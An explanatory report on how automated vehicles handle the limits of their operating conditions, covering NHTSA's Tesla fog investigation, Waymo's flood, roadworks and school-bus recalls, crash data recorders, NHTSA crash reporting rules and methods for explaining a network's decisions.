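Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean anything from an earlier alert to no collision. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it, and it has doubts about both the original detector and the updated one.

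Nine crashes are too few to show how often the detector fails, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. The count also doesn't show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unassisted driver, because that comparison requires the distance each has driven in fog. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by weather.

### From the first sign of fog to the handover

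In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA divides the detector's task into steps and asks how long each one takes in conditions where the system hands control back to the driver. The last column below gives a likely explanation for a bad result.

| Step | What NHTSA wants to know | What a bad result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises the obscurant | Time since it first came into view, and how the system identified it | The detector is insensitive or had too few training examples |
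| It decides whether to stay engaged | Time since recognition | The threshold demands too much evidence |
| It alerts the driver | Time since first detection | The software holds back alerts to avoid false alarms |
| It disengages | Time since the alert, and any braking, slowing or steering by then | The driver has too little time to take over |

The deciding and alerting intervals both start when the system recognises the condition. The total time from first view to disengagement is therefore the sum of the first, third and fourth intervals.

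The total delay alone would not show what to fix. Two cars might both alert the driver six seconds after a dust cloud comes into view. One might take nearly all of that time to recognise the dust, while the other recognises it in one second and then waits five for confirmation. The first car needs a better detector, and the second may need only a different setting.

Small delays matter at high speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when a dust cloud comes into view, hiding a stationary vehicle 200 m ahead. The system alerts the driver half a second after recognizing the cloud. The driver, who was relying on the system, takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

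| Time to recognise the dust | Time from alert to reaching the other vehicle if nobody brakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.7 s | The car stops about 20 m short |
| 4 s | 2.7 s | The car hits the vehicle at about 80 km/h |
| 6 s | 0.7 s | The car hits the vehicle at 100 km/h, before the driver reacts |

In the last row, as in NHTSA's findings, the alert comes before the crash but is of no use. An attentive driver would not need the alert and could slow down on seeing the dust. Tesla makes the same argument about Autopilot. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had disabled the system's ability to respond to hazards, or that they had to intervene.

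Level 2 drivers have no equivalent of the 10 seconds that Level 3 drivers get. The intervals in NHTSA's request would show how much time Level 2 drivers get in practice.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system recognises but drives through, and which it cannot recognise. Driving on may be reasonable in thin mist, but to answer, Tesla would have to state where it set the limit. When the system cannot recognise a condition, there are no intervals to measure and the driver gets no alert, so any warning has to come beforehand, in the manual or on the screen. Tesla can list only the conditions it knows the system misses, and some of the nine crashes may have revealed new ones.

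Another request covers the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Investigators could compare these distances with the car's stopping distance to find out whether it was going too fast for the fog, even if its detector worked promptly.

### Warnings that annoy drivers

A more sensitive detector would also raise more alerts on clear roads, and Tesla has already had trouble with another kind of false alarm. Owners complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph on the motorway with nothing in front of them. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, complaints increased when Tesla switched to cameras alone, but also after publicity about a related recall. After software updates, incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026.

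NHTSA closed that investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect. In a July 2026 letter, the agency asks which changes since April 2023 reduced false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

Drivers notice false alarms but may never learn that the system failed to give a warning. If a car drives through fog without warning its driver and encounters no obstacle, the owner has no reason to complain. This may help explain why NHTSA lists no owner complaints in the visibility investigation. Its information about the nine crashes came from Tesla, crash reports and the media. A manufacturer that tuned its detector by counting complaints would tend to make it less sensitive.

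The design of the alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alarm that sounded too often. NHTSA has asked for the reason and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' responses. It has also asked whether drivers can dismiss the alerts, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test both versions of the detector.

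### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk has given for dropping radar. He said that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik objects that a car need not be limited to human senses, and that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar.

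The comparison with people also leaves out the fact that people usually know when they cannot see, and they can slow down. Matching human vision on a clear day doesn't show that a system can detect when its vision has failed.

Musk's point about noise is stronger. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that radar can pick up misleading reflections and that software has to combine its readings carefully with those of other sensors. The car in the Delray Beach crash had radar, but its emergency braking required matching detections from the radar and the camera, which it never received. Tesla also said the braking system was not designed for crossing traffic. A second sensor helps only if the software can handle conflicting readings. In fog, the software could at least slow the car or warn the driver when the radar picks up an echo where the camera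 detects nothing.

Musk may once have been less certain about relying on cameras alone. According to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises reporting by Electrek, he acknowledged in private messages that adding high-resolution radar to vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. He also reportedly overruled engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras.

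During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has demanded the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public. Playtech notes that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario, so the title does not show that Tesla regarded removing radar as a mistake.

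Tesla has kept cameras as the only sensors and tried to improve their output. In April 2025 it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim is plausible for some kinds of glare, where useful light from the road reaches the camera but is lost in processing. The capability would help less in fog or dust, which scatter much of that light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the capability, how it performs in tests, and whether it would have helped in each of the nine crashes.

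Tesla has improved a related detector before. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, it released six updates to help cars recognise blocked cameras when owners move the cars remotely, and others that reduced missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA then closed its investigation of the remote-driving feature, citing few incidents and low severity. However, snow on a lens is probably easier to recognise than fog, because it stays in the same part of the image while the rest of the scene moves.

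### What drivers learn about the limits

If drivers decide where to use the system, they need to know where it stops working. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) suggests that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". NHTSA thus accepted, for the sake of argument, Tesla's view that drivers have this responsibility, and asked whether Tesla had told them.

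An email attached to that request describes conflicting messages from Tesla. In April 2024 the company assured NHTSA that it tells drivers to stay vigilant in its manual, on its screens and in its videos. Meanwhile, its social media account was reposting videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel, and the story of a man who had used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. NHTSA asked Tesla to make its messages consistent.

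The July 2026 request lists 15 later examples. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When another user wrote that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each example is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. The agency has not yet ruled on any of these questions, but a driver who believed either post would have little reason to take over on entering fog. The Benavides court case, over a fatal Autopilot crash, also dealt with who is responsible when a system is used outside its stated limits.

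Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of EA26002. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used heavily redacted federal records to report further deaths, but the fact that a system was engaged does not by itself show that poor visibility contributed to a crash.

The public may not learn the intervals even if Tesla has supplied them. Earlier in the investigation, Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case. Nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

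## What did driverless fleets do in floods, roadworks and school-bus stops?

Because a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to notice a flood or a closed lane, its operator has to decide beforehand where it may drive, and its software has to respond properly to whatever it meets there. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 because its cars had driven into floodwater, into freeway roadworks, and past school buses that had stopped for children. For each recall, Waymo had to send NHTSA a report on the defect and its remedy. The reports contain exact dates and some detail about the software, but they are Waymo's own account.

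### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it away (Engadget, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*). Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives the car's speed as roughly 40 mph, but that figure is probably the road's speed limit.

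Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, its cars tended to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. It left the cause field on the form blank. Difficulty judging depth may be part of the cause, because a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike from above. Slowing makes sense for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every large one would obstruct traffic whenever it rained. An ODD limit on water depth protects a car only if the car can measure the depth or treats an unknown depth as too deep.

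On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation". This is close to an ODD, although a company can restrict where it sends its cars without changing the conditions it designed them for. Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The new limits applied at once to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall, which covered the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The company's Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

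None of this changed how a car responds to deep water. Waymo called the new limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied a remedy, and required an amended report.

Later in May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. Waymo then suspended its service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. According to the Dallas Observer, it had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. The weather controls may have reacted too late to the storm, or the recall may not have covered the flooded streets because it applied only to faster roads.

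The suspensions were temporary. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) lists Dallas among the cities where Waymo was offering rides in November. But Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for the flood recall by early December.

### Freeway roadworks

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them.

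On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. A passenger on one such drive in May said the car sped up when there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

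Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. Suppose a car moves away from a slow lorry and into a coned-off lane. If the software did not recognise that the cones closed the lane, engineers would have to improve its recognition. If it recognised the closure but ranked the lorry as the greater danger, they would have to change the ranking. Waymo does not say how many cars each fault affected.

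Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May, this time until it had found and addressed the causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo installed new software on them between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered them. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

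In the autumn, Waymo's cars again drove through closed lanes that road crews had marked off with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo had adjusted its scope of operation just three days before the November 9 incidents to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures.

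Meanwhile, California's regulator had become concerned about two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

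On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents had followed a previous restriction and corrective action. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations before the DMV will consider lifting the ban. The company also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, but it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel.

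Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. The company is still working on a permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June software may have prevented other incidents, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how much it helped without knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update.

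### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed in front of the bus, near students getting off, and then along its other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

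Cars that behaved this way had first stopped or slowed for the bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they then drove on because of a feature meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved to clear the way.

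The rule about priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so a change elsewhere in the software had made it dangerous. A check of road type, weather or speed would have found nothing unusual. An update therefore needs new tests even when the ODD stays the same.

Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on the recall on 2 December, after the repair was complete.

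The fault in the August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six incidents that the city's school district had recorded since May 2025. Waymo said the fault caused its first known event on 22 September, so any incident before then probably had another cause.

Austin's school district had counted 19 school-bus incidents in the new school year when it wrote to Waymo in November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had refused. By mid-January the count was 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo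 Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings on one of the later incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a 35 mph road in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

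The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by another vehicle. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, one was Waymo's.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly and has yet to determine the probable cause. The wrong answer replaced the car's correct decision to wait, whereas in San Francisco's power cut the problem was that many answers came too late. Waymo could make a car stay stopped while its own software still detects the bus's signals, whatever the agent answers. But a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might then remain stuck, so asking a second agent might be a better safeguard.

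The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether a Waymo recall had adequately fixed its robotaxis' failure to stop for school buses. The investigation, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

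The cars may have improved even if most incidents came after the remedy, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was active for about eight weeks before Waymo completed the update, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. In an invented example with 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 21 in the next 50, most would come after the remedy even though the weekly rate fell by 83%. A real comparison would also need to account for school holidays and the number of cars on the road.

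The causes of the incidents matter more than their number, because Waymo may have corrected its rule about priority vehicles and still have cars that pass school buses for other reasons. In the January incident, for example, a person gave the car wrong information, which is not the fault described in the recall. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

### When a smaller ODD is a remedy

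| | Floods | Freeway roadworks | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car detected | Water that might be impassable | Not the ramp signs in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | The stopped bus |
| What it did | Slowed and drove on | Entered the closed road or lane | Stopped or slowed, then moved off too early |
| What Waymo changed | Weather controls and maps | Freeway access, then software | Software |
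| What happened later | Two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta | 11 incidents in autumn 2026 | Most of the incidents in NHTSA's query |

Waymo can prevent such incidents by keeping its cars away from a condition or by improving how they respond to it:

incidents = encounters × share of encounters in which the car responds wrongly

Suppose a fleet would encounter 100 impassable floods a year and drive into half of them. Weather restrictions that avoided 90% of the floods would reduce the number of cars driving into floodwater from 50 to 5 a year. Software that cut the share of wrong responses from 50% to 5% would have the same effect. Using both would reduce the number to one every two years. The restrictions may be available the same day, while the software may take months, so narrowing the scope of operation first is reasonable.

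How well an exclusion works depends on whether the company can identify the excluded condition in advance, without relying on the part of the system that failed. Freeways are on the map, so a car that cannot recognise a closed lane can still avoid every freeway. Waymo's narrower change of 6 November was meant to reduce exposure to closures, which requires knowing where they are, and three cars entered closed lanes within three days. Road authorities announce some closures beforehand, but crews can start early, and the police give no notice before they slow traffic.

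Floods are only partly predictable. A company can map low-lying roads and follow the forecast, but a local storm may flood a street unexpectedly. Even if the company excludes flooded roads from its operating conditions, a car that reaches deep water still has to stop.

Excluding school buses from a robotaxi's ODD would achieve little, because they are an ordinary part of city traffic and the car cannot predict when one will turn the corner and stop in front of it. The exclusion also wouldn't fix a rule that makes the car move when it should wait. The same rule applied to public buses and could have caused problems there too.

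As a temporary measure, however, the Austin district's request was practical. Waymo would have needed only a clock and a map of the district to comply, and the 12 January incident happened during the hours on the district's list. Those hours total 8 hours and 10 minutes, about a third of the day, and probably account for much of Waymo's business. They also would not have covered buses on school outings. Waymo evidently thought its software update was enough, but an incident two months later suggests that the district had reason to ask for more.

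Restrictions can move risk elsewhere. A robotaxi that can't use freeways has to make the same trip on city streets, where it meets more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the Californian ban is likely to affect routes, ride length and cost. If some passengers drive themselves instead, the effect on safety also depends on how safe Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers.

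### Waymo's safety record

Driverless fleets compare very well with human drivers on the available crash figures. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter. In May 2026, after 170 million driverless miles, the company said its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92% (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026)).

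These are the company's figures, but NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that crashes per million miles were falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

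The record includes collisions such as the one with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but it contains little about closed lanes or school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway incidents, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous those incidents were. If each of the 11 autumn incidents had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of having none, so they are too few to rule out a serious risk to road crews.

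Waymo's average crash rate over 170 million miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions. When Waymo parks its cars during a storm, it logs no miles in that storm, while some people still have to drive. A fair comparison with human drivers would leave out their crashes in the conditions Waymo avoids.

School buses allow a more direct comparison with human drivers. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. That may be true, but the violation counts alone can't show it, because robotaxis are a small part of Austin's traffic. Testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each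 encountered.

Waymo can correct a mistake in thousands of cars within two weeks, as it did with the rule about priority vehicles. No campaign could change how people drive that quickly. But the cars also make the same mistakes. Seven of them entered Bay Area roadworks on one day, and the update that made cars drive past school buses had reached the whole fleet before Waymo found the fault.

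## What can a vehicle's records, or its own account, show about why it acted?

A car may drive into fog because its cameras didn't detect the fog, because its monitor was still confirming a low visibility reading, or because its designers permitted driving in fog of that density. Investigators can't distinguish between these causes from skid marks and witnesses, so they need the vehicle's own records, which help only if the vehicle stored the relevant data.

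### Reconstructing an ODD exit

Suppose a Level 3 car crashes in fog. The table lists the records an investigator would need. Its entries are invented, and their times are counted back from the impact.

| Record | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Fog appears in the camera images at −14 s | When the system could first have noticed |
| Estimated conditions | Visibility 230 m at −12 s, 190 m at −9 s | When the system's own estimate crossed the limit |
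| Monitor state | Confirmation timer starts at −9 s; monitor reports an exit at −7 s | How long the monitor waited, and why |
| Alerts | Takeover request at −7 s | How much time the driver had |
| Planned path | Constant speed until −3 s, then braking | What the system intended, even if the driver overrode it |
| Software version | Release installed a week earlier | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
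| ODD in force | Visibility of at least 200 m | Which limit applied at that moment |

The fog was in view for five seconds before the estimate fell below the limit, and confirmation took another two. The driver then had seven seconds to take over. Engineers would probably start with the visibility estimate, although distant fog is hard to judge. If the car had stored only the time of the takeover request, the record would not show that the fog had already been in view for seven seconds.

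The software version and the ODD in force matter because both can change quickly. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars behaved at school buses, and the company narrowed its scope of operation on the day of the San Antonio flood. A car that restricts its own ODD after a sensor fault may finish a trip under different limits from those it started with.

### What the recorders keep

An ordinary event data recorder typically keeps a few seconds of readings, such as speed, braking and airbag deployment, that help investigators reconstruct the physics of a collision. The UN regulation on these recorders, in the version on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects privacy, but investigators then need another source, such as the police, to establish whether the car was on an approved motorway or driving after dark. The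 regulation also does not require readings from a sensor that was not working at the time, and a failed sensor may be the reason the car left its ODD.

Regulators are extending these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) covers vehicles that either a driver or an ADS can operate, and keeps the same exclusions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a further proposal to add driver-assistance data and more frequent readings. According to meeting notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group chose ten readings a second over two in March 2026, despite industry objections about the burden. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 m between readings at two a second and 3.6 m at ten a second.

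Those changes matter most for Level 2 cars, because the UN's other recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), applies only to an ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the DSSAD must record the time of events such as activation, deactivation, ODD exits and fallback responses. Around a trigger such as a collision, it must also record continuous data on the vehicle's motion and from its sensors. The drafters moved this guidance into the annexes of the new ADS regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists changes to the recording specifications as late as June 2026.

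An April correction, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. In the invented crash, these images would begin just as the car issued its takeover request, so they would omit the previous 7 seconds, when the fog was visible and the system had not yet responded.

A system can presumably log an ODD exit only if it detects one. If a car left its ODD by driving into fog and the system failed to detect this, the log would have no exit entry, just like the log of a car that never left its ODD. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the visibility estimates or the images. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the guidance mentions neither the system's weather estimates nor its planned path.

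Event times can still settle important disputes. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, lists useful log entries, including whether the ADS was in control, when it issued a takeover request, and what it did to prevent a takeover it judged unsafe. Such a log can show, for example, that the ADS was driving and that a fallback began two seconds before the impact, but it may not explain why the fallback began so late.

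Another gap is near misses, which the drafting group has discussed recording. According to its March 2026 notes, the concept and its safety value still need clarification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the group had also deferred a decision on ordinary event recorders for automated vehicles because the requirements for these recorders overlap with those for the DSSAD.

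Investigators must also be able to read the data and trust it. Sidley notes that the draft GTR included protections against unauthorised access and manipulation. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an investigator could retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer stores it in the car or elsewhere. The car's own display would show when the system was switched on or off, but access to the exact times would be restricted to protect personal data.

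### The Standing General Order

US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers a crash if an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its system handed over control just before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system did not switch on.

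Companies must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, they must also report crashes that require a vehicle to be towed, and many that cause only property damage. NHTSA's order covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not trigger a report, though NHTSA can still investigate if it learns of the incident some other way.

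The company states on the form whether the vehicle was within its ODD at the time. The company defines the ODD itself, and a yes or no does not show which condition failed or when the system detected the failure. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep that answer confidential, along with the version of the automation feature and the written narrative. The agency still receives the full report, but it withholds those parts from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

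A manufacturer may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed ODD could show competitors where its system is weak. However, an outside researcher studying ODD exits would need the three fields most.

Tesla was the only ADS operator that used these exemptions to withhold all of its crash narratives until May 2026, when it released 17, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in at least two of them. Readers of the redacted reports could easily have attributed those crashes to the software.

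Some explanations of why a vehicle acted are not public. Two Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes when they were involved in fatal crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons they were stationary. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its answers about eight reported incidents confidential.

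Even a published narrative may explain little about why a vehicle acted as it did. In September 2026 an SUV crossed three lanes in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo car head-on. In a narrative reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026), Waymo states that the car "began to slow to yield" and that its Level 4 system was engaged. Waymo does not say there when the system detected the SUV, or give any other manoeuvre the system evaluated. The crash may well have been unavoidable, but readers cannot establish that from the narrative alone.

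### The 2025 amendment

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares it with the previous one.

| | Previous version | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital treatment, vulnerable road users | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Level 2 crashes in which towing is the only criterion met | Reportable | Not reportable |
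| Minor ADS crashes | All reportable | Damage over $1,000, or the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Later updates | Any materially new information | New information in specified fields, including the narrative |
| Crashes involving several reporting companies | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Months without a reportable crash | Report required | No report required |

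NHTSA found the one-day deadline burdensome and of little use because its follow-up often began several days later. It estimates that the amended order will produce 9,574 reports and updates a year and take companies 19,208 hours, down from 31,319.

NHTSA also reasoned that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. But Cruise did not point out in its first meeting with the agency, or in its early reports, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Neither direct contact nor the old deadlines guaranteed a complete account. An accurate narrative depends on the company, so quick access to the recorded data would be a better check than an earlier deadline.

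Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the attempt to streamline the order but criticised it for doing little about under-reporting. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to turn the order into a permanent rule that might cover more types of incident and require companies to report fleet size and mileage. NHTSA considered 14 public comments in 2026 and has kept the order unchanged for now.

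### Crashes that nobody can find

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers differ widely in what their cars record and transmit. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and a manufacturer without a data link may hear of a crash only if the owner mentions it. A company with better data may therefore appear to have more crashes. NHTSA also does not collect mileage under the order, so the reports cannot be used to calculate crash rates.

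Tesla collects a great deal of data from its cars, but it may still miss relevant crashes. During the investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined.

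The agency's summary does not describe the faulty labels. Suppose a company has 100 crashes with its system engaged but has labelled only 80 of them correctly. A search for that label will miss the other 20. If 10 of the 100 crashes happened in fog and five of those also lack a weather label, a search by label will find at most five of the fog crashes. The raw recordings may still exist, but somebody would have to know which ones to examine.

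### Highlighted images and counterfactuals

Raw recordings show what reached the sensors, but not which parts of it led a neural network to act. One way to investigate this is to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. For each pixel xᵢ, a program calculates how much a small change would alter an output y, such as the braking command:

importance of pixel i = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

Suppose a car brakes behind a lorry carrying traffic lights, and the highlighted pixels cover the lights. The highlighting suggests that the lights affected the decision to brake, but not whether the network took them for working signals or for a load about to fall off.

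Such pictures can also look convincing without reflecting what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones and found that some highlighting methods still produced much the same picture. An investigator should therefore test a method on the vehicle's own network before relying on it.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different action, such as "it would have braked if the visibility estimate had been below 200 m". For a written rule, engineers can read this off the rule. For a neural network, a program searches for the smallest change to the input x that produces the other action:

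minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = brake

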